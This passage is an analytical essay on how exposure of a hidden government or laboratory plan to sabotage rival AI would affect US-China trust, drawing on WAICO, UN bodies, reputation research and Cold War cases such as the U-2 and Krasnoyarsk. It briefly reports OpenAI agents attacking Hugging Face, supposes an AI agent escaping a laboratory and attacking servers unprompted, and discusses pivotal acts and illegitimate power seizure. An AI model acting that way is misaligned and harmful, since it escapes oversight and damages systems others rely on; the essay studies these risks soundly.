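The other members might escape some of the suspicion. The exercise on agents went ahead without the Americans. Britain, which has far more money for testing, already coordinates the network. But most of the leading models are American, and the other institutes cannot test them before release without the companies' permission. If the institutes distanced themselves from Washington, they could keep their methods but lose access to many of the models they most need to examine.

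### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

Most governments have no safety institute to lose. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. India is the only one of the five founding members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, that has not joined (Vajiram & Ravi, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks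 after the ceremony, and by November WAICO had 38 founding members.

Experts disagree about what the organisation will do. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 expects it to spread China's approach by training officials and setting technical standards. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, thinks it mostly relabels work that China already does with individual countries. The concrete promises so far are training courses, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather warning system.

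If Blablová is right, WAICO does not really compete with the safety institutes. It offers AI to countries that lack it, while the institutes measure the dangers of models others have built. A country can reasonably want to belong to both, as Kenya does.

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess published research. The other is a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first two meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel has little that a saboteur could use, since it does not hold unreleased models or inspect data centres. Exposure of a unilateral plan could still harm the panel indirectly if companies or governments became more secretive and published less for it to assess.

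Some governments want a stronger UN body. David Edelman told Brookings that he heard people at a UN conference in Geneva in mid-2026 ask for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that poorer countries felt they were "receivers, not givers of the rules of AI". He doubted that an international organisation could keep up with the technology, and pointed out that "intergovernmental" usually means that companies are not invited. Excluding companies would make it harder for one of them to use such a body as cover, but the body would then need another way to learn what they were building.

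If an American plan were exposed, demand for a UN agency would grow, but the UN would have little American support to lose. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

Suspicion that safety is a pretext for withholding technology has already spread beyond China. The day after Trump's speech, Pakistan warned the Security Council that measures taken "in the name of safety must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO and a close partner of China, so this is weak evidence of what undecided countries think. Pakistan's foreign minister also told the Council that keeping human control over AI was the top priority.

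### Would other countries change sides?

Governments can easily make speeches and sign agreements, so the chips and models that countries buy are better evidence of where they stand. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) adds that China was the first of the 38 to do so.

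An American order in June 2026 cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models until the government lifted it. This was a small test of how foreigners react when the United States withholds AI. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) treated the order as a reason for South-East Asian countries to resist American demands for loyalty, and Blablová thought such reversals made China look like the steadier partner. WAICO's founders signed their agreement five weeks after the order, but China had been preparing the agreement for much longer, so the timing is weak evidence that the order prompted them to sign.

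South-East Asian countries still deal with both powers. Indonesia, a founder of WAICO, is providing the land and power for a data centre that will run 170,000 Nvidia chips from early 2027. Malaysia, another founder, has said its neutrality includes buying from both Nvidia and Huawei. Singapore and the Philippines have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group meant to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Washington has drafted a letter warning the group's members that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". If it sends the letter, some of them may have to choose between the two powers even if nobody exposes a unilateral plan.

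China is courting poorer countries with cheap, open models and infrastructure, according to INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute. A government can download an open model and keep it, whatever happens in Washington or Beijing. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, his team tried to defend it with closed American models. The models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. A country that learned of a secret American plan might make the same choice for its hospitals or power grid without leaving any international forum.

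Some countries could gain influence from a scandal. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when great powers cannot verify each other's AI, technically able middle powers can mediate and certify what each side is doing. Its cases are South Korea, Singapore and India. Singapore has useful experience because it led half of the joint exercise on agents. But Beijing might not accept a member of Pax Silica as a neutral judge just after discovering an American plot.

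Unlike the June order, a plan to stop all rival AI would probably require disabling data centres in countries that had no part in the rivalry, because Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. A government that found one of its data centres on the target list would have a much stronger grievance than one that had lost access to a chatbot. It might buy Huawei chips and move closer to China, or it might ask its Chinese tenants to leave.

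## Can rivals reach AI agreements without trusting each other?

The damage to inspections, dialogues and safety institutes matters only if governments need some trust to make agreements. Many people who work on US-China relations think governments don't. On their view, rivals make deals that suit them, and a leaked plan would not change that. Washington and Beijing may also distrust each other so much already that the leak would make little difference. Some political scientists also doubt that states pay much attention to each other's past behaviour.

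### Interests instead of trust

David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, told Brookings that it happens in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He said the US and Chinese governments do not trust one another on AI or on many other issues. But both worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and about criminals using it for hacking. He pointed out that Washington and Moscow discussed such dangers during the Cold War.

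Chinese experts say much the same. Teng, a speaker quoted by China Daily, wanted the two countries to cooperate only on shared risks, and called this "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy treats distrust as a reason to talk, since a suspicious government may mistake a hack by an AI system for a deliberate escalation. By that reasoning, a government that had just discovered a sabotage plan would need a hotline even more.

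The Cuban missile crisis supports this view better than anything in the recent history of AI. In September 1962 the Soviet government declared that it had no need to station missiles in other countries. On 18 October Gromyko, who had answered Baruch in 1946 and was now foreign minister, told President Kennedy in person that Soviet help for Cuba was purely defensive. Kennedy already had photographs of the missiles. Even after this deception was exposed, the two countries agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

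Neither the hotline nor the test ban required much trust. A hotline does little harm if the other side lies on it, and each superpower could detect most of the banned tests with its own instruments. The lie about Cuba did not cause the dispute over inspections that kept the treaty from banning underground tests, because that dispute had begun years earlier.

The comparison still makes agreement look slightly too easy for a government caught with an AI plan. The missile crisis had brought both countries close to nuclear war, which gave their leaders a much stronger motive to agree than a leaked document would. Khrushchev also took the missiles home, and American crews counted them on the decks of Soviet ships. Nobody could watch a government withdraw malicious software in this way.

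Shared interests explain agreements that each side would want to keep even if it thought badly of the other. Chinese officials, for example, can be confident that Americans don't want terrorists to have smallpox. But each government may want a limit on AI training only if the other complies. A unilateral AI plan is also a threat from the other party to the agreement, not from a third party as in Edelman's examples.

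### Is there any trust left to lose?

In the worked example of a leaked plan, a government that started below the trust threshold had no agreement to abandon. Sceptics can say that the United States and China are already in this position. If hardly anyone in Beijing believes that Washington would keep a joint limit on AI, there would be no treaty even without a leak.

This is probably right about a treaty in the next year or two. Politics aside, Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution that combines the technical skill to test models, authority over national security and access to the country's leader. So even if the two sides trusted each other completely, they could still struggle to produce an agreement that worked. Estimates of the harm from exposure should count only the agreements that had a real chance.

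Officials can distrust a rival in one respect and rely on it in another. On 8 September 2026, as Lim and Kok reported, the United States formally accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, and twelve days later its Treasury Secretary proposed an AI alert system to a Chinese vice-premier. People often do business with competitors they suspect of stealing from them, but they are much less likely to give those competitors the keys to their building after learning of a plan to burn it down.

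A Chinese official can be certain that the Americans want to stay ahead and still doubt that they would attack Chinese data centres. Evidence of a real plan to attack them would remove that doubt, much as the Snowden leak removed doubts about Dual EC.

Trust could also grow if nobody destroyed it. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that the AI talks would produce substance "only after mutual trust is built". If he is right, exposing a unilateral plan would mostly prevent trust that officials might have built later. This loss cannot be measured, and a sceptic may fairly doubt that the trust would ever have developed.

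### Do states judge each other by their past behaviour?

Even if the exposure of a hidden AI plan came as a shock, it would harm later agreements only if officials used the old plan to predict what the planner would do next. Research on reputation is relevant, but much of it is about resolve, a state's willingness to fight rather than back down. A hidden AI plan mainly raises doubts about whether a government is honest and keeps its promises.

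Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) makes the best-known case against the idea that backing down ruins a leader's credibility. Press read records of leaders' private discussions to see why they believed or dismissed an opponent's threats. His cases were German views of Britain and France before the Second World War, and American and British views of the Soviet Union during the Berlin and Cuban crises. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. He let the deadline pass, then issued another in 1961. Although he had backed down, American officials became more worried, because Soviet nuclear forces were growing. Press concluded that leaders judge a threat by whether the opponent has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to do so.

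A Chinese official who reasoned like this would care a good deal about a leaked plan, at least at first. A plan still in force is current behaviour, and if it came with working tools for disabling data centres, it would also be evidence of current American power. Press's finding is a better objection to the claim that the damage would last, because once the tools stopped working, the official would look at the new balance of power and largely forget the plan.

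People often cite Jonathan Mercer alongside Press, but his theory supports the opposite conclusion about a hidden plan. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Mercer studied how leaders explained one another's conduct in three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia. He started from the psychological finding that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances. Opponents welcome a rival's decision to back down, so they assume it had no choice and do not expect it to back down again. On Mercer's reading, Russia's adversaries did not conclude that it lacked resolve when it gave way over Bosnia in 1909.

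Mercer's theory predicts that Chinese officials would blame an American plan to sabotage their AI on the American character, because the plan would be so unwelcome to them. If Washington then cancelled the plan and opened its files, they would say that the scandal had forced it to. Officials who already thought badly of the Americans would learn less from the plan, but changing their minds afterwards would be very hard.

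Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo answered both critics in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They argued that crisis records are the wrong place to look, because a state with a fearsome reputation may never be challenged, leaving no crisis to study. They also rejected the contrast between reputation and interests, because officials infer a rival's interests partly from its past actions. In statistics on military disputes between states, they found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new disputes, and that the effect went beyond the circumstances of the earlier quarrel.

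That result does not apply to a hidden AI plan, because nobody would accuse the planners of lacking resolve, but the two criticisms still apply. Chinese officials could not work out American interests first and then set the leaked plan aside, since the plan would be some of their best evidence of those interests. Researchers who studied only the negotiations that took place after a scandal would miss the ones that no government bothered to propose.

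Anne Sartori's *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) is closer to the question because it deals with honesty. In her model, when a state is caught bluffing, others ignore its threats for a while, which gives it a reason to threaten only when it means it. She tested this on military disputes since the early nineteenth century and found that states that had recently bluffed were worse at deterring opponents. Her main historical example is China's warning in 1950 that it would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed into the North. The Americans did not believe it, and China entered the war. Sartori argued that China had damaged its credibility by threatening to take Taiwan and then not doing so. There are other possible explanations, such as Washington's distrust of the Indian ambassador who passed on the warning.

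The states in Sartori's study could no longer make believable threats. A government caught preparing sabotage would have the opposite problem, because other governments would believe its threats but not its promises to refrain from carrying them out. Her mechanism should apply to promises too, but her data do not test this.

Michael Tomz studied governments' promises to repay debt in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), which covers three centuries of lending. No court can easily force a sovereign state to pay, so lenders have to judge whether it will. Tomz found that new borrowers paid higher interest than established ones, and that the extra charge shrank as they kept up their payments. Lenders also considered the circumstances. Defaulting during a general slump hurt a government's reputation less than defaulting when it could have paid, and governments that unexpectedly kept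 paying during the Depression improved theirs. Tomz found little evidence that lenders relied on military force or trade sanctions, rather than reputation, to get repaid.

Of these studies, Tomz's applies best to a hidden plan. A government that kept a sabotage plan in case a joint limit collapsed would resemble a borrower that defaults in a slump. A government that was ready to use the plan while its rival complied would resemble a borrower that refuses to pay when it can afford to. But a bank can charge an unreliable borrower nine per cent instead of six and still make money, while a government that fears losing its independence has no similar way to offset the risk. The closest it can come is to demand more inspections, which the government with the plan may be unable to accept without exposing its own data centres to attack.

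None of these researchers studied a government that prepared an attack while negotiating limits on the weapon it meant to use. Their work gives fairly good reason to expect that officials would remember a broken promise, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would still care after ten years and a change of president.

### From accusations to a hotline

The autumn of 2026 offers a partial test, because the U.S. and China accused each other of theft and containment while negotiating about AI. Shortly before the September talks, both governments signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. The accusations about copied models came after the signing, followed by China's angry response to Amodei's essay.

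On 20 September Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the wider economic consultations candid and constructive. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that a notification system "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust". It would need only contact points, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures.

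For a few days, little seemed likely to come of this. Trump posted on the morning of 24 September, just before he met Xi in Washington, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China felt the same (Roytburg). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

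China confirmed both the next day, but the governments did not even agree on a name for the technology. The White House said both sides would call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

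The United States and China continued both their talks and their disputes in November. On the 10th, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). On the 16th, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In an interview after returning home, Bessent said that competition over AI had "nothing to do with" their understanding on military decisions. He also said that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne).

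As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The dialogue's next session was due that month, but by early December neither side seems to have announced results from one, apart from what the leaders discussed in Shenzhen. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

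These events support Edelman's view. The same officials traded serious accusations and made a modest agreement within three weeks, and new chip restrictions did not stop the next summit. But they did so partly by avoiding anything that needed trust. They left out chips and published no threshold for reporting an incident. Neither government accused the other of preparing to destroy its AI industry, so the autumn's events show that a hotline can survive resentment about theft and containment, but not that it would survive a sabotage plot.

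The agreement may also depend on the personal relationship between Trump and Xi. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries were "never going to have a problem" while the two of them were in charge. If a leaked plan turned out to have Trump's approval, it would damage the relationship that made the autumn's agreements possible. If the plan turned out to be a company's, Xi might accept Trump's word that he had known nothing about it.

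The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea, gives some idea of how such a channel might fare. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from it and conclude that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. Even so, China broke off the maritime meetings, along with other talks, over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Both countries still wanted their ships to avoid collisions, but Beijing wanted to show its anger more, and it could easily break off an AI channel after a scandal for the same reason.

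### Which agreements need the most trust?

The trust an agreement needs depends mostly on how much a government would lose if the other side cheated and how soon it would find out. The ranking below is a judgement, and good verification could move some of the entries.

| Agreement | Possible loss if the other side cheats | Trust needed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Almost nothing | Very little | Agreed, with few public details |
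| Incident notices | A false explanation delays the response to an attack | Little to set up, more to believe a notice | Agreed in outline |
| Action against criminals and terrorists | Wasted effort and some shared secrets | Little, unless it restricts one side's companies | Under discussion since May |
| Exchange of testing methods | Some technical knowledge | Little for published methods | Bessent expects it |
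| Human control of military AI | Severe, if anyone relies on the promise | Little to announce, a lot to rely on | Announced by Bessent |
| Limits on training | Possibly a lasting lead | A lot, though less if both can detect large projects | Proposals only |
| Intrusive inspection | The layout and weaknesses of data centres | A lot | Proposals only |
| Shared pause | Possibly a decisive lead within months | The most | Proposals only |

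Rivals can easily agree to set up a hotline, but using it well is much harder. Suppose that after a sabotage plan has come to light, an American official calls Beijing to say that an AI agent has escaped from a laboratory and is attacking Chinese servers without anyone's orders. If Chinese officials did not believe this, they would repeat the American mistake of 1950, when Washington dismissed a warning from Beijing. The caller could help by sending facts that Chinese engineers can check for themselves, such as which stolen passwords the agent is using. Those facts would make the warning useful even if Chinese officials did not trust the caller, whereas an assurance about American motives would be useful only if they did.

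Action against criminals and terrorists needs little trust as long as each government polices its own territory. It would need more trust if it restricted open models, which anyone can download, including criminals. Chinese companies give away many of the best open models, so a rule against releasing them would hurt China more than the United States. If an American plan were exposed, Chinese officials would have good reason to ask whether the United States was worried about terrorists or about competition.

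The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has an odd place in the ranking because relying on it would take great trust, yet neither government has to rely on it. Neither can see whether a human is really making the decisions in the other's command centres. But each has its own reasons not to let a machine start a war, and each can keep its defences exactly as they were. Leaders can announce agreements like this during almost any quarrel, partly because the announcement changes so little.

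MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the official talks at the least demanding end of this range. They want the two sides to share technical practices without negotiating, rather than attempt anything resembling arms control. Amodei proposed going further when he spoke to the UN Security Council in September. He would begin with rules that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways for governments to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alert system instead, which makes sense if they want to begin with the part that needs the least trust.

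Rivals need much more trust to agree on training limits. They need less of it to limit the largest projects, which they can watch from outside, than to limit smaller projects or research.

A shared pause needs the most trust because a cheater could gain an advantage so quickly. If AI can speed up its own development, a few months of secret work might give the cheater a lead that the other side could never close. The government that kept its word would also have stopped the research that might have protected it. Two governments could agree to pause without trusting each other if monitoring could catch a cheater within weeks, but nobody has built such monitoring yet.

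## Could trust be rebuilt after exposure?

If a plan to disable a rival's AI were exposed, the two governments would eventually have reasons to negotiate again. Washington and Moscow faced a milder version of this situation several times during the Cold War, when one caught the other in a serious deception.

### The U-2 and the test ban

In the spring of 1960 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were close to an agreement on nuclear testing. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts how the negotiators had agreed to ban all but small underground tests, and to suspend those for a time. They left it to a summit in Paris that May to settle how many inspections each country would accept and how long the suspension would last.

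On 1 May 1960, a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane. American officials said it was a weather plane whose pilot had blacked out. On 7 May, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev revealed that he had the pilot alive and most of the plane, including its camera. According to the Office of the Historian's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*, Soviet radar had been picking up these flights, which began in 1956. Moscow had kept quiet because complaining would have revealed that it could not shoot the planes down. So Khrushchev learned little from the wreck, but the flights were now public knowledge.

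The Office of the Historian thinks Khrushchev would have gone ahead with the summit if President Eisenhower had denied knowing about the flights and the United States had apologised. Instead, Eisenhower acknowledged knowing all about them and called them necessary. If Khrushchev had let that pass, he would have seemed to accept an American right to spy.

In Paris, Eisenhower said the U-2 flights had stopped and would not resume, and he proposed United Nations aerial surveillance of any country that agreed to it, including the United States (*Statement by the President Concerning the Position Taken by Chairman Khrushchev*, 1960). But he would not apologise, and Khrushchev went home and waited to deal with the next president.

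The test ban treaty followed in August 1963, three years and three months after the U-2 came down. Relations first got worse. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to Kimball and Boese in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. By the time of the treaty, the United States had a new president, satellites had replaced the U-2 over the Soviet Union, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides. Kennedy had also promised in June 1963 that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not.

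In July 1963, Khrushchev still regarded inspectors as spies. He refused to allow even one inspection, and compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon. The 1963 treaty therefore did not ban underground tests, whereas the 1960 draft would have banned the larger ones. The U-2 incident was only one reason for his refusal. Moscow had already rejected aerial inspection in 1955, and Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was.

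The reconciliation also alarmed China. Burr and Montford describe how Kennedy's advisers considered military action against China's nuclear programme, and how Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to sound out Khrushchev about acting together. Khrushchev ignored the hint, but Beijing saw the test ban talks as a move against China. It exploded its first bomb in October 1964. If Washington and Beijing reconciled after an AI scandal by agreeing on limits for everyone, the countries they left out might react the same way.

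### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower to build new radars that warned of a missile attack, but only at the edge of its territory and facing outwards. A radar deep inside the country might be meant to guide interceptors, which the treaty strictly limited, towards incoming warheads. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building a very large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space.

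The Krasnoyarsk radar was actually an early-warning radar, and Moscow had apparently put it in the wrong place to save money. The sites that the treaty permitted were in the far north, where the weather was brutal and there was no infrastructure to support construction, according to the American arms control expert Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), which draws on a book by two former Soviet specialists. American hardliners took the radar as evidence that Moscow wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war, and the Soviet cover story made the cost-saving explanation harder to believe.

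Moscow gave way slowly on the radar. In December 1986 the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote in an internal note, since published by George Washington University, that it contradicted the ABM Treaty. In July 1988 the Soviet government offered to dismantle it if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). The Americans replied in August that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). Construction stopped that October, and Moscow then proposed turning the station into a space research centre.

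In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev promised to take down the radar station without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, which was the size of the Egyptian pyramids, was "an open violation" of the treaty, and that the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Americans saw no sign of demolition until May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

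The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, which greatly reduced their long-range nuclear weapons, in July 1991. This was eight years after the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and less than two years after Moscow admitted that it violated the ABM Treaty. But an unrepaired violation can block one agreement without blocking others. In December 1987, while Moscow was still defending the radar, the two countries signed a treaty abolishing their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

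It is hard to say how much of the recovery came from tearing down the radar, because Gorbachev also badly wanted START and the Cold War was ending. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, reviewed 35 years of American compliance reports and found that Moscow kept its promises better when relations were good. Ford was a senior State Department official arguing for strict verification, but the pattern suggests that some apparent repair is a by-product of better relations.

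### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that provided cover for researching and producing new biological weapons. Western intelligence agencies had suspected a programme for years, but Western leaders confronted Gorbachev only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in late 1989. Documents published by Hoffman (2010) show Soviet leaders debating how to handle the cover-up while they rebuffed American and British protests.

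The best account of what followed is a chapter in *Verification Yearbook 2002* by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who went on all the visits. In January 1991, an American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes. The negotiations beforehand had lasted long enough for the staff to clean up and prepare stories. At one institute, a technician admitted to working on smallpox, and senior officials contradicted him. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that milling machines kept in containment were for grinding salt.

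The prospects for rebuilding trust improved in April 1992, when Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, confirmed that the programme had existed. That September his deputy foreign minister admitted that banned work had continued until March 1992, as The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* reported. In the same month Russia, Britain and the United States made the Trilateral Agreement, which promised access to any non-military biological site at any time.

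The agreement still failed. Kelly's explanation has several parts:

- **Military sites stayed closed.** Biopreparat was on the edge of the programme, and the inspectors never reached the centre.
- **Russia never gave a full account.** The Americans and British described their own past programmes in confidence in April 1994. Russia offered a presentation six months later that fell well short of what they expected.
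- **The accused demanded equal treatment.** Russian teams visited American and British sites in return, which allowed Moscow to make accusations of its own.
- **The same people stayed in charge.** Many senior directors who had taken part in the illegal work kept their jobs.

The victims also lost interest because other business with Russia seemed more urgent and easier to settle. The process ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which Washington did not answer.

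Thirty-five years after Pasechnik's defection, the U.S. State Department (2025) judged that Russia had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and still had an offensive one. Nobody outside Russia ever saw enough to be sure of this, and the United States is not neutral. Its view has also changed over time. Ford quotes a 2005 report that found a continuing offensive programme and a 2010 report that found no sign of one but could not establish whether Russia had got rid of everything it inherited.

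Despite the distrust, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START six months after those first unhappy visits, and Russia complied with it. Nuclear missiles were much easier to count than biological weapons, so the Americans could check them without believing what Russia said about anything else.

### What repair required

Admission helped less than the other steps usually recommended for rebuilding trust. Eisenhower's admission of the U-2 flights helped to sink a summit because he defended the flights. Yeltsin's admission of the Soviet biological weapons program raised questions that his officials would not answer. Shevardnadze's admission that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty worked better, although he left a good deal out, because Americans could watch the radar being torn down and did not have to rely on his word.

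New leaders made repair easier in all three cases, since Kennedy, Gorbachev and Yeltsin could blame someone else. But the Russian case suggests that a new president does not reassure other countries if the old directors still run the laboratories. After an AI plot, a rival would want to know what had happened to the engineers and executives as well as to the president who approved it. Replacing a discredited body may also help, and the UN tried this with its weapons inspectors for Iraq.

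To rebuild much trust, a concession also has to be one that a sincere government is far more likely to make than a hostile one, 4.5 times as likely in the worked example of a leaked plan. Demolishing the radar probably did not meet that standard by itself, because even a cynical Soviet government that wanted START would have given up a badly placed radar. Gorbachev's larger concessions were more convincing, including his December 1988 announcement that he would cut half a million troops without asking for anything in return. The trust theorist Andrew Kydd used concessions like these to explain how the Cold War ended.

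Negotiators can easily misjudge what a concession is worth. In September 1989, Shevardnadze met the American secretary of state, James Baker, and dropped a demand that START depend on limits to American missile defences. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty* described this as a breakthrough. But Shevardnadze then insisted that Moscow could leave START if the Americans broke the ABM Treaty, which made the concession look much smaller (Los Angeles Times' *Disagreement Seen on Soviet Concession*).

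Major concessions can also create resentment at home. Soviet generals thought that Gorbachev had given away too much in the 1987 missile treaty. Probably by the mid-2000s, Russia had secretly begun developing a missile that the treaty banned, and the treaty ended in 2019. Krepon suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that the generals wanted to win back what Gorbachev had conceded. If a government gave up an AI lead to regain trust, some of its officials would probably start planning to recover that lead.

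### Why an AI plan is harder to dismantle

An AI plan would be much more like the biological programme than the radar. Nobody could hide a second 30-storey radar, but a leading model's weights fit on a few hard drives. If an American company deleted a model in front of Chinese witnesses, the witnesses could not know whether it was the only copy.

The model may also have a legitimate use. Biopreparat's fermenters and test chambers could serve medicine or war, and a model that finds security flaws can help repair or exploit them. A company could reasonably refuse to destroy its best defence against hackers. Even if it agreed to destroy the model, the engineers would remember how they built it, and a year later an ordinary commercial model might do the same things.

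Chips are easier to watch. A stolen or hidden model needs a lot of computing power to attack every rival at once, so the planner could shut down some large data centres or put them under outside monitoring, and satellites could confirm part of this. But the United States has so many data centres that giving up a few would prove little, and giving up most would be a large sacrifice for any government after a scandal.

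The planner could instead hand over everything it had prepared for the attack, including the flaws it had found in Chinese systems and any malicious code already inside them. Chinese engineers could check and fix each item, and the planner would lose those weapons. This might be the closest equivalent to tearing down the radar. But it would have the same weakness as Russia's account of its germ programme, because the Chinese would still worry that the planner had left something out.

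Inspections might also anger private companies, as they did in the 1990s. When Russian inspectors wanted to visit two Pfizer sites, the drug company feared for its trade secrets so much that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene. Kelly thought the resulting anger in the American drug industry contributed to the US rejection of a wider inspection system in 2001. AI companies guard their secrets at least as closely. If Chinese inspectors came to look for the remains of a plot, companies that had nothing to do with it might turn against inspections permanently.

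Time may be the largest difference between the three recoveries and the AI case. The quickest recovery took more than three years. If a lead of a few months in AI can be decisive, the governments would have to make their most important decisions long before trust returned.

### What could be done beforehand

Measures taken before a scandal have an advantage over those taken afterwards because nobody can say the scandal forced them. Most of these measures are at an early stage.

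The simplest step toward rebuilding trust is for laboratories to renounce unilateral action publicly. Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that they should not plan pivotal acts, but no leading laboratory is known to have explicitly promised not to. The nearest commitments are more general. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that it would avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power, and would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instructs the model not to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution does not fully cover models trained for specialised purposes, and people who believe they are preventing extinction may consider their power legitimate.

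A promise not to commit sabotage is easy to make, and someone planning sabotage would make it too. The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons program, the year after it signed the treaty banning such weapons. A clear renunciation would still be useful, because an employee who came across a sabotage plan would know at once that it broke company policy. But if a rival learned of the plan, the broken promise would make the company look worse than if it had said nothing.

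Outside auditors could check whether a laboratory's plans match its promises. Amodei's 2026 proposals for audits and outside evaluators mainly concern model safety and the speed of development. An auditor looking for a unilateral plan would also need board papers, government contracts and records of how the company used its chips. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, recommended in 2025 that companies share information about their use of compute, partly to make it harder for a small group to seize power with AI. Compute records are probably better evidence than board papers, because careful plotters would write little down. Ordinary auditors would still have no access to classified work.

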